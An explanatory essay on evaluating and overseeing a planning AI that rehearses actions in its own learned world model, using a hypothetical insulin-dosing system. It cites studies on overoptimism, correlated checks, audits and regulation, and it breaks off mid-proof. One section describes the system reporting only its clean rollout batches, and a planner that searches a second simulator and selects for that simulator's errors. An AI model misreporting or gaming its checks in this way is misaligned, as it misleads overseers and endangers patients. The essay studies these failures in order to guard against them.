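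New real data can help more than a better search. In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) measured regret on a scale where the best available action scores 0 and a random one averages 1. When only 0.5% of the training clips departed from a default action, their standard model had an average regret of 0.69. Adding 300 clips of the missing actions reduced this to 0.44. Pessimistic rules given the same clips scored between 0.43 and 0.50, so most of the improvement came from the clips. Comparing more than 16 candidates didn't help at this level of coverage. But in one domain with ten times as many unusual clips, going from 16 to 128 candidates halved the regret of their best-trained model.

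Where new data would be dangerous or expensive to collect, people could correct the model's rollouts instead. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes showing people pairs of simulated sequences and asking which is more realistic, for instance one in which an agent walks around a wall or one in which it passes through. After 1,600 such comparisons, answered by a program with access to the true rules rather than by people, a model of small mazes made 97% of its predictions correctly, up from 88%. People can easily see that an agent shouldn't pass through a wall, but few could tell from a glucose curve whether a patient's response to 18 units of insulin is realistic.

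No remedy can remove the problem completely. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, apart from trivial cases, a world model that doesn't rank policies exactly as reality does will put some pair of them in the wrong order, if the planner can choose from a continuous range of policies. The paper also shows when such reversals must be small. Suppose that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and that the model's probabilities for the next state are never wrong by more than δ. Then reality and the model can't each prefer a different policy by more than ε in total reward, as long as the effective horizon (roughly, how many steps ahead count) is less than

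√(ε/δ)

With δ = 0.001 and ε = 1, this is about 32 steps, but a six-hour glucose forecast in five-minute steps has 72. δ also has to hold for every action, including an 18-unit injection, for which nobody has measured δ.

### A second model with the same blind spots

Another remedy is to choose the action with one model and evaluate it with another. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that this can fail. They simulated the resettlement of refugees in cities, using data in which no assignment method could improve on random assignment. The usual evaluation method, which estimates unobserved outcomes with a predictive model, still reported employment gains of around 60%. They also give mathematical examples in which large false gains remain even when the two models are trained on separate data. Separate data remove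 errors caused by chance in one sample, but not a bias that both models share because they simplify the world in the same way or pull their estimates towards zero where data are scarce.

The researchers surveyed 55 *Management Science* papers and found that all but two relied on model-based evaluation. Where chance determined past decisions, they prefer to use the real outcomes of cases in which the past decision matched the one now proposed. After they privately shared their criticism with two refugee resettlement teams, one team used this kind of method to establish that its gains were real. The hospital can't do the same for 18 units because no past decision matches that amount.

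A small calculation shows how little a second check may add. Suppose that the insulin AI's rollouts miss 10% of dangerous doses, and that a second simulator also misses 10%. If m is this miss rate and ρ is the correlation between the two simulators' misses, the probability that both miss a dangerous dose is

m² + ρ m(1 − m)

| Correlation between misses | Dangerous doses in 1,000 that pass both checks | Caught by the second check, out of the 100 that the first missed |
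|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 28 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45 |
| 0.8 | 82 | 18 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

With a correlation of 0.8, the second simulator catches only 18 of the 100 doses that the first one missed. A much cruder simulator that misses 30% of dangerous doses would catch 70 of them if its misses were independent of the first simulator's.

Two insulin models trained on the same confounded records could easily make highly correlated predictions, because both would learn that large doses act weakly. Wang and colleagues warn that systems whose predicting and acting parts share data and internal representations are at risk of "common-mode failure", in which one fault defeats several safeguards.

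### Grading the simulator as a safety tool

Car makers already have a way to take such dependence into account. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, grades the software tools that engineers use in development. Engineers consider whether an error in the tool could introduce a safety fault or leave one undetected, and how confident they are that some other step would prevent or catch the error. The answers give a tool confidence level:

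| Could a tool error affect safety? | Confidence that something else would prevent or catch it | Tool confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| No | Any | 1 |
| Yes | High | 1 |
| Yes | Medium | 2 |
| Yes | Low | 3 |

Despite the name, a higher tool confidence level means that the tool needs more scrutiny. A level 1 tool needs no qualification, which is the standard's term for showing that a tool is fit for its purpose. To qualify a level 2 or 3 tool, engineers can point to a record of successful use, assess how the supplier developed the tool, test the tool itself, or show that the supplier built it to a safety standard. For the most hazardous vehicle functions, ISO 26262 recommends the last two methods most strongly.

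The standard doesn't cover hospital software, but its reasoning applies to the insulin AI. An error in the world model could lead to a fatal dose. If staff inject 18 units based only on the rollouts, nothing is likely to catch the error first, so the world model is at level 3. A doctor who compares the dose with the patient's earlier responses might justify level 2. A second network trained on the same records wouldn't justify a better level if it catches only 18% of the first one's misses. Glucose readings taken after the injection wouldn't justify one either.

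At level 3, the developers would have trouble providing any of the four kinds of evidence. The world model has no record of use at 18 units, and there are no real outcomes to test it against. A well-run development process doesn't show what the network learned, and building a tool to a safety standard normally starts from a specification, which the learned rule lacks.

### Selective reporting and outside assessment

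A system that reports its own rollouts can also leave some out. Suppose that, according to the world model itself, 18 units causes a dangerous low in one rollout out of 10,000 on average. The probability that a batch of 10,000 contains no low is

0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37

If the system runs ten such batches, the chance that at least one is clean is 1 − 0.63^10 ≈ 0.99. Reporting only the clean batch would be accurate but misleading.

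This can happen without anyone intending it. Developers might discard rollouts that look like software faults, retrain the model after a bad result, or choose the estimate of earlier insulin that makes the forecasts look most sensible. Early stopping can have the same effect. Ni and colleagues cut off a rollout when the model becomes too uncertain, which is reasonable in training. But if 3,000 of the insulin AI's 10,000 rollouts stopped after two hours, "no lows" would mean little for the remaining four hours.

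An outside assessor would therefore need more than a summary:

| What the assessor obtains | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Every rollout, including those that stopped early and those for rejected doses | Missing bad results, and how many candidates the planner compared | Errors in the world model |
| Fixed versions of the model, planner and scoring rule, with a record of earlier versions | Changes that the developers made after seeing a bad result | Errors in the version they kept |
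| The means to run the rollouts again with new random draws and starting states | Lucky batches and convenient assumptions | Errors that recur in every run |
| A simulator that other people built from other data | Many of the errors that the planner exploited or the policy shares | Errors common to both simulators |
| Real outcomes of comparable doses | Errors in the forecasts themselves | Harms too rare to appear in the sample |

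An assessor who reruns the simulation exactly can confirm only that the report matches what the program did. The EU's rules for driverless vehicles already make such reruns possible. To learn about the patient, the assessor needs a different simulator or real outcomes.

The UVA/Padova simulator could provide a second opinion on the 18-unit dose if the developers hadn't used it to train or adjust the insulin AI. The assessor would also have to limit the planner's access to it. If the planner can test 1,000 doses on the second simulator and keep the one that does best, it will select for that simulator's errors too. Similarly, a small penalty on the round-trip check is weaker evidence that the plan is sound once the planner searches for plans with small penalties.

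### When the AI's own model is the best available

The AI's own model may be more accurate than anything an assessor could build. Its developers may have millions of records, while an outside team has a few thousand and a set of simplified equations. The AI's model may also use this patient's history. Letting a cruder simulator veto doses will sometimes block a good one and leave a patient at 400 mg/dL for longer than necessary.

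This is a good argument for using the AI's model, but accuracy on ordinary doses doesn't settle which model to trust for a dose that the planner selected. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 15 mg/dL for the AI's model and 30 for an outside simulator. The AI's model is better for a dose that a doctor picked without consulting either. But if the planner uses the AI's model to pick the best-looking of 100 equally good plans, and the errors are independent, the AI's forecast for that plan is about 38 mg/dL too high on average. The outside simulator's forecast is right on average and typically off by 30, so it is more accurate for that plan. If the AI's errors for different plans have a correlation of 0.75, however, its typical error for the chosen plan is only about 23, and the AI's model is better again. Developers could find out which case applies by measuring the errors for doses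 that the planner chose, within the range where staff can safely give them.

An independent check is expensive because a second team needs its own data, clinical experts and time. Giving that team access to the first team's model may also raise problems of patient privacy and trade secrecy. Two companies may pay for separate simulators that still share most of their errors because both companies bought records from the same hospitals. Collecting real outcomes costs even more, since a study needs thousands of patients to include dozens of dangerous lows. A regulator can require this work once for each version of a device, but a nurse can't arrange it when treating one patient at night.

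An easier option is to let someone else propose the doses. The *CriticJEPA* experiment suggests that a model can still rank actions usefully if nobody has optimised them against it. Liu, Fang and colleagues trained a separate network to propose actions and used the world model only to choose among them. The chosen actions ended slightly closer to the goal than those from the long search, and the model's average overoptimism fell from 17.4 to 1.2. In the hospital, a doctor could suggest three or four doses within the protocol and have the insulin AI compare them. The AI would still overestimate the winning dose a little, but much less than if it had searched through thousands.

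## How much weight clean rollouts can carry

Suppose a doctor, rather than the planner, had chosen the 18 units. The hospital would still have to decide how much weight to give 10,000 clean rollouts. If staff had given 18 units to 10,000 similar patients without a dangerous low, hardly anyone would hesitate to give the dose again. Whether the rollouts deserve similar weight depends on whether a simulation produces evidence about the world, as an experiment does, or only works out what its assumptions imply.

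### Simulation as experiment or as argument

Beisbart and Norton (2012), in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, distinguish two ways of gaining knowledge. In discovery, people observe the world, often after interfering with it. In inference, they draw conclusions from what they already know. Monte Carlo simulations, which use random numbers, can look like discovery because nobody knows the result until the program has run, and the same is true of rollouts from a probabilistic world model. Beisbart and Norton argue that Monte Carlo simulations are still inferences. They describe each simulation as a very long argument made of simple steps, in which random numbers determine which step comes next.

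One of their examples is a program that estimates π/4, the area under a quarter of a circle with radius 1, by drawing random numbers x between 0 and 1 and averaging √(1 − x²). In one series of runs it gave 0.816 with 100 numbers, 0.796 with 1,000 and 0.785 with 10,000, while the true value is 0.7854. The formula determines the value that the estimates approach. If someone had typed √(1 − x³) by mistake, more numbers would have brought the estimate closer to 0.841. Similarly, more insulin rollouts give a more precise estimate of the share of lows that the world model implies, which may differ from the share among real patients.

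Other philosophers consider simulation closer to experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to John von Neumann, who noted that physicists were carrying out difficult experiments just to find facts they should have been able to derive from theory. *Why computer simulations are not inferences* accepts that simulations follow the logic of arguments but denies that people use them or learn from them in the way they use or learn from arguments. It calls them "surrogate experiments", which people knowingly perform on the wrong kind of thing.

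This disagreement matters less for the hospital than it might seem. Even after a real experiment, such as a trial of insulin in healthy volunteers, someone would still have to argue that sick patients respond similarly. And a simulation can be strong evidence even if it counts as an inference. According to the encyclopedia, a simulation based on the best celestial mechanics represents the planets' orbits better than any experiment could. But that simulation starts from laws that astronomers have tested for centuries, while nobody has tested the network behind the insulin AI's rollouts at 18 units.

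### What a match with data can establish

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argue that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system. They take "verify" to mean "show to be true", which is much stricter than what engineers mean by it. Natural systems are open, so something the model leaves out can always affect the result. A wrong model can also match the data, sometimes because its errors cancel out, so a match doesn't prove the model right.

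Such a cancellation could easily happen with insulin. Suppose that each unit lowers a patient's glucose by 20 mg/dL and that no earlier insulin is active. A faulty model assumes 15 mg/dL per unit and adds a fall of 50 mg/dL from earlier insulin. For a dose of 10 units, the model correctly predicts a fall of 200 mg/dL. For a dose of 18 units, starting from 400 mg/dL, the model predicts that glucose will fall to 80 mg/dL, but it falls to 40.

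Oreskes and her co-authors cite a review of five groundwater studies in which none of the models had accurately predicted what later happened. They write that observations can still confirm a model to some degree, and that more numerous and varied observations confirm it more strongly. But they think models are mainly useful for helping people decide what to study next. When public safety is at stake, they say, the modeller must show how well the model matches the world and where it stops matching. They also advise scientists to be suspicious when asked to use a model to validate a predetermined result. The insulin AI's report comes close to this, since the planner had already picked the dose.

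Eric Winsberg, the philosopher who warned that simulation results aren't automatically reliable, looks beyond a model's equations for reasons to trust its results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that the results depend on theory but also on approximations, programming tricks and laborious calibration, often in areas where there are few observations to check them against. Modelling techniques earn trust over years of use, much as laboratory instruments do. The UVA/Padova simulator has earned some trust of this kind through its established physiology and long use in diabetes research. A newly trained network has earned little, and when its developers retrain it, they partly replace the network that earned that trust.

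The encyclopedia also describes computational reliabilism, the view that people may trust a process they can't inspect if it gives true results most of the time. This standard would suit a learned world model better than a demand to understand its weights. It would support forecasts for 6 units if the model had a good record with such doses, but not forecasts for 18 units, for which there is no record.

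In reply to Oreskes and her co-authors, engineers can say they only claimed to show that a model is good enough for a stated use, not that it is true. Philosophers call this an adequacy-for-purpose view, and Wendy Parker is its best-known defender. On this view, adequacy depends on the model, its target, its users, their method and the circumstances. A model can succeed once without being reliable for that type of use. If the patient received 18 units and came to no harm, the forecast would be right that night, but the hospital would learn little about whether to trust the next one.

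It can be hard to find out whether a model is adequate. In *Model Evaluation*, Parker (2024) lists obstacles that include limited observations, the opacity of models and doubts about how to measure quality, and all of these apply to the insulin AI. Parker and Alisa Bokulich also want people to judge data by purpose. In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) uses an example from microbiome research to argue that this works badly when the people who generate the data are separate from those who use them. Hospital records could raise the same problem. A nurse who writes down a dose for the next shift has no reason to record exactly when the patient ate, but a developer may later need that detail to train a glucose model.

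### What a system gains from its own rollouts

Beisbart and Norton's position leads to an argument about systems that rehearse in their own world model:

1. The system calculates its rollouts from the weights of the world model, its estimate of the patient's state, the proposed dose and a stream of random numbers.
2. The weights and the estimate reflect only observations that the system already had.
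3. The dose is the system's own proposal, and the random numbers carry no information about the patient.
4. A calculation can't contain more information about the patient than its inputs do.
5. Therefore the rollouts add computation but no observation of how this patient responds to 18 units.

In symbols, let Y be the event that the patient has a dangerous low, W the weights, S the estimated state, a the dose and R the set of rollouts. Then

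P(Y | W, S, a, R) = P(Y | W, S, a)

The equation describes an ideal reasoner who immediately sees everything the weights imply. Real people and AI systems don't, which is why they run simulations. Beisbart and Norton accept that people can gain new knowledge by inferring a conclusion they didn't already know. For example, someone who knows two large numbers still has to multiply them to learn their product.

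Hospital staff can therefore learn from rollouts, which might show that two injections, each harmless alone, overlap at three in the morning and cause a low. If the lows occur only in rollouts where more than 4 units of earlier insulin are still active, staff know to check the amount still active before they inject. Rollouts can also reveal a mistake in the model, as when 100 simulated units of insulin fail to cause a low. A nurse who has never seen the training records learns something about them from the forecast, even though the system gains no new data.

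Philosophers have debated whether simulations can surprise people as experiments do. The encyclopedia cites Parke, who argues that simulations often surprise the scientists who run them, and Currie, who holds that one kind of surprise occurs only when theory comes into contact with the world. Both points apply to rollouts, which may surprise developers by showing what their network has learned, though only measurements can show that it has learned something false.

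This argument applies to rehearsal in the system's own model. A simulator that other people built from other patients' data would draw on observations the insulin AI lacks, so running rollouts in that simulator could add evidence as well as computation.

### The ceiling set by model error

If each rollout has a probability p of showing a dangerous low, the probability that n independent rollouts are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this equals 0.05, or roughly

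p ≈ 3 / n

For 10,000 clean rollouts, the upper bound on p is tight, at about 0.03%. But p is the probability of a low in the model, and it equals the patient's risk only if the model is right about this patient and this dose.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for the other possibility. Let X be the harmful event and A the claim that the argument for safety is sound. Then

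P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A safety calculation provides only P(X | A). Suppose there is a 5% chance that the insulin AI's world model is seriously wrong about the 18-unit dose, and that a dangerous low would then follow 10% of the time. The second term is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%. Adding the bound from the rollouts gives these totals:

| Clean rollouts | Bound on the risk if the model is right | Bound on the total risk |
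|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.78% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.53% |
| 1,010,000 | 0.0003% | 0.50% |

A million more rollouts would reduce the total risk by less than 0.03 percentage points, leaving the hospital with a risk of about 1 in 200. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the model is wrong, so no number of clean rollouts could bring it much lower.

The 5% and the 10% are invented, and 5% is an optimistic chance of serious model error for a dose so far above the records. If that chance were 50%, the second term would be 5%. Developers could estimate the chance by testing how often the model fails in comparable extrapolations, but they would need 59 tests without a failure to claim 95% confidence that it is below 5%. Real injections avoid this problem because their outcomes don't depend on the model. If 300 similar patients had received 18 units without a low, the same calculation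 would put the risk below about 1%.

Ord and his co-authors worked out the formula for catastrophes with tiny estimated probabilities. In their example, a report estimates a one in a billion chance of catastrophe. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. They consider even a one in a thousand chance of a flaw optimistic, and cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals.

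"Probing the Improbable" divides the ways an argument can fail into bad theories, bad models and mistakes in calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Repeating the calculation with the same omission would have given the same wrong answer. For mistakes in calculation, the paper cites studies of hospital drug charts that suggest errors in about 1–2% of doses. A wrong entry for an earlier injection could invalidate all 10,000 rollouts for a patient even if the world model were perfect.

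Their main case is the safety of particle colliders. One analysis put the risk that an American collider would destroy the Earth at less than 2 in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that the argument was flawed. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers found a flaw, but their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, so an argument for safety can be flawed even when there is no danger. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which considers how courts should treat such estimates, quotes the physicist Lisa Randall calling a low risk estimate "meaningless" when its assumptions are far more uncertain than the estimate suggests.

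If the model is wrong, the true risk of a low could be higher or lower than the rollouts suggest, but there is far more room for it to be higher. The rollouts put the risk at 0.03% or less, and as Ord and colleagues argue, when an estimate is already close to zero, practically any other value is higher.

A more serious worry is that the argument would rule out every action, since any forecast might be wrong. Ord and his co-authors consider someone who fears that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. There is no plausible way for this to happen, and not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous. Insulin is different because large doses could plausibly act more strongly or for longer than the model predicts. The argument doesn't rule out ordinary treatment either. For a 6-unit dose, the hospital has thousands of real outcomes that directly limit how high the risk could be.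 It also has to compare any risk from treatment with the risk of leaving glucose at 400 mg/dL.

People can lower the ceiling's 0.5% by adding a second argument that could hold even if the world model failed. A safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider used several such arguments about black holes. They would decay quickly, any that didn't would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, and even stable, neutral ones would grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. For the insulin dose, the second argument could be a doctor's estimate based on the patient's earlier responses. If that estimate also indicated a safe result, and would catch half of the cases in which the model was dangerously wrong, the 0.5% would fall to about 0.25%.

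### When an alarm tells more than a clean result

The ceiling describes how far clean rollouts can lower the estimated risk. How far they do lower it depends on how often the model predicts harm for dangerous doses and for safe ones. Call the result an alarm if the rollouts show more lows than a set limit, and clean otherwise. The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability for a dangerous dose divided by its probability for a safe one. If s is the share of dangerous doses that cause an alarm, and f is the share of safe doses that do, then

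likelihood ratio of an alarm = s / f

likelihood ratio of a clean result = (1 − s) / (1 − f)

The new odds of danger are the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio. The invented figures below start from a 10% risk that the dose is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9.

| | Model that misses most dangers | Model with many false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous doses that cause an alarm (s) | 30% | 98% |
| Safe doses that cause an alarm (f) | 2% | 40% |
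| Likelihood ratio of an alarm | 15 | 2.5 |
| Likelihood ratio of a clean result | 0.71 | 0.033 |
| Risk after an alarm | 63% | 21% |
| Risk after a clean result | 7.4% | 0.4% |

With the model that misses most dangers, an alarm raises the risk from 10% to 63%, while a clean result lowers it only to 7.4%. With the model that gives many false alarms, an alarm is weak evidence of danger, but a clean result is useful evidence of safety. If alarms are more common for dangerous doses than for safe ones, an alarm shifts the odds more than a clean result when the false-alarm rate f is lower than the miss rate 1 − s, and less when it is higher.

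Robot models with an optimism bias miss many failures, so their clean rollouts deserve little weight. The released model that Xu and colleagues tested predicted a clean outcome for 79% of the runs that succeeded and 70% of the runs that failed. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, so a clean prediction gave almost no reassurance. After further training, a clean prediction roughly halved the odds of failure, and an alarm nearly doubled them.

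They also tested how well the model recognised failure three-quarters of the way through recorded robot episodes. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 10%, the further training raised the share of failures it caught from 53% to 70%. This raised the likelihood ratio of an alarm from 5.3 to 7 and lowered that of a clean result from 0.52 to 0.33. But these episodes were part of the training data, so the model might do worse on new ones. Using the retrained model's scores to pick the best of several actions also did not improve the robot's success by a statistically clear margin.

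*DreamTrue* gives another example of what training can change. In its comparison with a conventional simulator, the older world models had a best-fitting line of

predicted success = 0.919 × true success + 0.087

so a policy that always failed would appear to succeed about 9% of the time. For the new model, *DreamTrue* reports a slope of 1.032 and an intercept of −0.009, which removes nearly all of this false success. The average error in the predicted rates fell from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

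The ratio should be applied once, to the verdict of the whole set of rollouts. Multiplying it once for every rollout would be valid if they were independent checks, but 100 rollouts of one dose share the same weights. If the model underestimates the effect of 18 units, it does so in all of them. With a ratio of 0.71, multiplying across 100 clean rollouts would wrongly reduce the odds of danger by a factor of several hundred trillion. Developers have to measure the ratio by comparing whole-set verdicts with real outcomes for many doses.

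The likelihood ratio can also change once a planner selects the doses. If the insulin AI proposes only doses with clean rollouts, every proposal the nurse sees has clean rollouts, whether the dose is safe or dangerous. Among those proposals the ratio is exactly 1, so the nurse learns nothing more from the clean rollouts.

### How simulated and real trials combine

Simulation can do more when developers have some real outcomes as well. Suppose that 100 patients receive doses of up to 10 units, and their lowest glucose readings average 118 mg/dL. For the same patients, the world model predicted an average of 126. The developers then simulate 10,000 other patients drawn from the same population and get an average of 131. It seems that the 100 patients happened to have slightly lower readings than usual, since the model's forecasts for them were 5 mg/dL lower than for the rest. The developers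 can correct for this:

estimate = 118 + β × (131 − 126)

Here β is how strongly the simulation adjusts the real average. With β = 0.8, the estimate for the whole population is 122 mg/dL. The model's forecasts are too high by several mg/dL, but this bias cancels because the formula uses only the difference between two simulated averages.

Statisticians call this method control variates. In its basic form, prediction-powered inference is the same calculation with β = 1: it takes the large simulated average and subtracts the average error measured on the paired cases. Both methods require paired results, meaning a real outcome and a simulated one for the same case. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show how much the pairing helps. With n real trials, k extra simulated ones, and a correlation r between the paired results, the best choice of β gives an estimate with variance

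(σ² / n) × (1 − r² k / (k + n))

where σ² is the variance of a single real result. If k is very large, the second factor approaches 1 − r². Each real trial is then worth 1/(1 − r²) trials without simulation.

| Correlation between paired results | Worth of one real trial | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 81% |
| 0.99 | 50 | 98% |

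The gain is small unless the correlation is high, and chance variation can limit the correlation. If unpredictable events caused half of the variation in patients' lowest readings, even a perfect model would reach a correlation of only about 0.71. Each real trial would then give as much information as two trials without the model.

This formula needs the correlation between single paired trials. Most robot studies report a different one, which the 2026 survey *Robotic Video World Models* explains as measuring whether policies with high real success rates also have high simulated ones. For example, *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* reports r = 0.983 across the success rates of six policies, each averaged over 90 sessions. Putting this figure into the formula would suggest that every real trial is worth 30, but the correlation between single trials is usually much lower than one between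 averages. The same problem applies to the 0.88 that *PlayWorld* (2026) reports across policies.

### Savings in robotics and driving

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, measured how much simulation could reduce real-world testing of a robot arm. They built digital copies of about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, for a conventional physics simulator. One policy had learned only to pick up a tomato and put it on a plate, and the team tested it on the other objects too. They combined 60 paired trials with up to 700 extra simulations to calculate a range for the policy's average score on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulations reduced the width of that range from 0.187 to 0.16. By their measure, achieving the same reduction without simulation would have taken over 25% more testing effort on the real robot.

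They also tested π0, a general-purpose robot policy, from several starting positions. In one test, the simulator predicted some of the variation between trials, which reduced the number of real trials needed by over 20%. In another, they left out the hardest starting position. The remaining trials mostly succeeded, the simulator couldn't predict the small differences between them, and it no longer reduced the number of real trials needed.

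Luo and colleagues, at NVIDIA and Harvard, estimated how close a driving system's car came to other vehicles at intersections. Their simulator reconstructs recorded road scenes with a neural network, so they could pair each real drive with its simulated copy. With 138 paired events and 781 extra simulated ones, they got an estimate as precise as 807 real events would have given. They also tried the method on a four-legged robot, where the simulator was almost useless for predicting how accurately the real robot followed commands.

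| Test | Correlation between paired results | Saving possible with unlimited simulation | Measured saving in real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, tomato policy | 0.72 | 52% | Over 25% |
| Robot arm, π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 35% | Over 20% |
| Robot arm, π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | Almost 0% | None |
| Car at intersections | 0.995 | 99% | 83% |
| Four-legged robot | 0.07 | 0.5% | Almost none |

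The measured savings are smaller than the formula allows. Badithela and colleagues used a method whose guarantee holds for any number of trials, and they kept β at 1, which probably accounts for much of the gap. In the driving test, the number of simulations limited the savings. There were 919 events, 138 of them real, so even a perfect simulator could make each real event count as at most 919/138 ≈ 6.7 events.

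More simulation improves an estimate of real performance only as far as the correlation between simulated and real results allows. Badithela and colleagues tested this for the π0 policy by sampling as many as 50,000 extra simulations, with replacement. The range for the policy's average score stopped narrowing by about 5,000 simulations, at a width set by the 60 real trials. This measured limit is similar to the limit on how much evidence clean rollouts can provide.

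Developers can sometimes improve a poor simulator by learning how its errors depend on the situation. For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues used 50 of their 200 real trials to fit a correction based on the commanded speed and direction. The correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.62, but they couldn't reuse those 50 trials for the estimate, and its variance fell by only about 6%.

The driving result is impressive, but the case was favourable because the simulator started from a recording of each real scene and the same driving policy produced both the real and simulated results. A world model that predicts the effect of an unfamiliar dose has no recording to start from. Badithela and colleagues used an engineered simulator and left measuring the correlation for learned world models to later work.

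The savings reported in 2026 mostly concern other tasks. *WorldSample* (2026) used a world model to train real robots and reached 95% success on two tasks with 33% and 50% fewer steps of real interaction. This reduced the real interaction needed for training but doesn't show that fewer trials were enough to judge the finished policy. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) tries to get more from 100 real trials by choosing which conditions to test, such as camera viewpoint or table height. This can help even without a good simulator.

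### Rare harms and untested doses

Both ways of combining trials estimate an average, but safety decisions often depend on rare events. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss safety problems that an average hides, and they leave extending it to extreme outcomes for future work. The hospital could treat the rate of dangerous lows as an average by counting each low as 1 and every other outcome as 0. But high correlations are hard to reach for rare events. Suppose 2% of patients have a low, and the world model predicts 75% of those lows with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The correlation between predicted and real lows is then about 0.67, so each real patient is worth about 1.8. A study that needed 3,000 patients without the world model would still need nearly 1,700 with it.

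These patients also have to resemble the ones the hospital wants to treat. A correlation of 0.9 measured at doses up to 10 units may not hold at 18. Without any real outcomes at 18 units, the developers can't measure the model's bias there, estimate the correlation or choose β. The formula multiplies the number of real trials, so simulation can't make up for having none at 18 units. If the developers ran a supervised study with 20 injections of 12 units and found a correlation of 0.9, unlimited simulation could make those 20 results worth about 105 at that dose.

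## Judging single actions at run time

A regulator approves one version of a model for a stated use. After approval, an insulin AI that reads a glucose sensor every minute could rehearse a new action after each reading, or 1,440 times a day for each patient, and no regulator would see those rehearsals. The model may also change if it keeps learning from the patients it treats.

With fixed weights, a regulator can at least test the network that will make the forecasts. If the network retrains every night, hospitals stop using the tested version after a day. Wang and colleagues list updating as one of the stages at which a world model can become unsafe, and warn that errors can persist through updates. For example, an insulin AI that overestimates the effect of evening doses would give small ones, so it would collect no records of larger evening doses that could correct the mistake.

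### Approving a model that changes

Vehicle regulators mostly deal with this by freezing the software. In 2022 a UN working party held that a new version of AI software must be approved if it matters for a vehicle's approval, and a carmakers' representative agreed, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). A year later, an expert at the working party praised CLEPA and OICA's *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), a paper from suppliers and carmakers, for highlighting good practice in developing, testing, freezing and deploying software. Developers can still train a copy on new data and submit it as the next version. The drawback is that patients or passengers don't benefit from an improvement until it passes.

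For medical devices, the FDA can shorten the delay by authorising a predetermined change control plan. It issued guidance on these plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024. The maker describes in advance which changes it intends to make, how it will test them and how they could affect safety. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new submission each time. A plan for the insulin AI might allow monthly retraining for doses up to 10 units if each version passes a fixed test on new patients. Raising the limit to 18 units would need a separate review, because the approval didn't cover doses that high.

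The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI for drugs covers the "life cycle maintenance" of models that stay in use for years, with drug manufacturing as its main example. It notes that regulators typically assess output that a model produced at one point in time, but some of these models can adapt without human intervention. The draft recommends that companies monitor performance continually and plan how often to check it and what would trigger a retest. After a change that affects performance, they may have to retrain the model, repeat parts of the credibility assessment and report the change. Companies can also agree with the FDA beforehand on which changes they may make without asking.

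All of these tools judge versions of a model. A version that passes may still give a bad forecast for a particular patient.

### Monitoring after approval

Regulators also require manufacturers to report what happens on the road. Under the EU's rules for driverless vehicles, manufacturers must notify the authorities of critical occurrences "without delay", according to the European Commission. A critical occurrence is a collision that happens while the automated system is engaged and injures someone enough to need medical assistance, sets off an airbag or causes damage above a threshold. Manufacturers have one month to report certain other problems they need to remedy, such as driving outside the conditions the system was designed for. A yearly report gives rates per hour or kilometre and must show that performance is consistent with the safety assessment made before the vehicle went on sale.

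The new UN rules, which are not yet in force, take a similar approach. Manufacturers will have to report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, and vehicles must carry data recorders. Sidley adds that the draft required manufacturers to investigate safety-relevant events and use the findings to refine their list of hazards.

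The insulin AI's developers could likewise compare predicted and actual lows for each range of doses. But this takes time when harm is rare. Suppose an update raises the rate of dangerous lows from 1% to 2%. After 100 doses, the hospital would expect two lows instead of one, which could easily be chance. After 1,000 doses, it would expect 20 instead of 10, which would be hard to attribute to chance, but by then about ten extra patients would have had a dangerous low. If the hospital gives 200 doses a week and the model updates weekly, those 1,000 doses would come from five different versions.

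### Why outcomes may not show what to repair

When a system does badly, its developers need to know whether to repair the world model or the planner. Zhu and colleagues prove in *Dual-Frontier* (September 2026) that developers can't always find this out by watching the system in use, however long they watch.

Their proof uses an agent with three possible actions, here called A, B and C. Success is worth 1 point and failure nothing.

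1. The world model predicts that all three actions fail.
2. The planner compares only A and B, and chooses A when they tie. It therefore always chooses A.
3. In reality A always fails, C always succeeds, and B succeeds with an unknown probability p.
4. The agent always scores 0, although C would have scored 1, so the total loss is 1.
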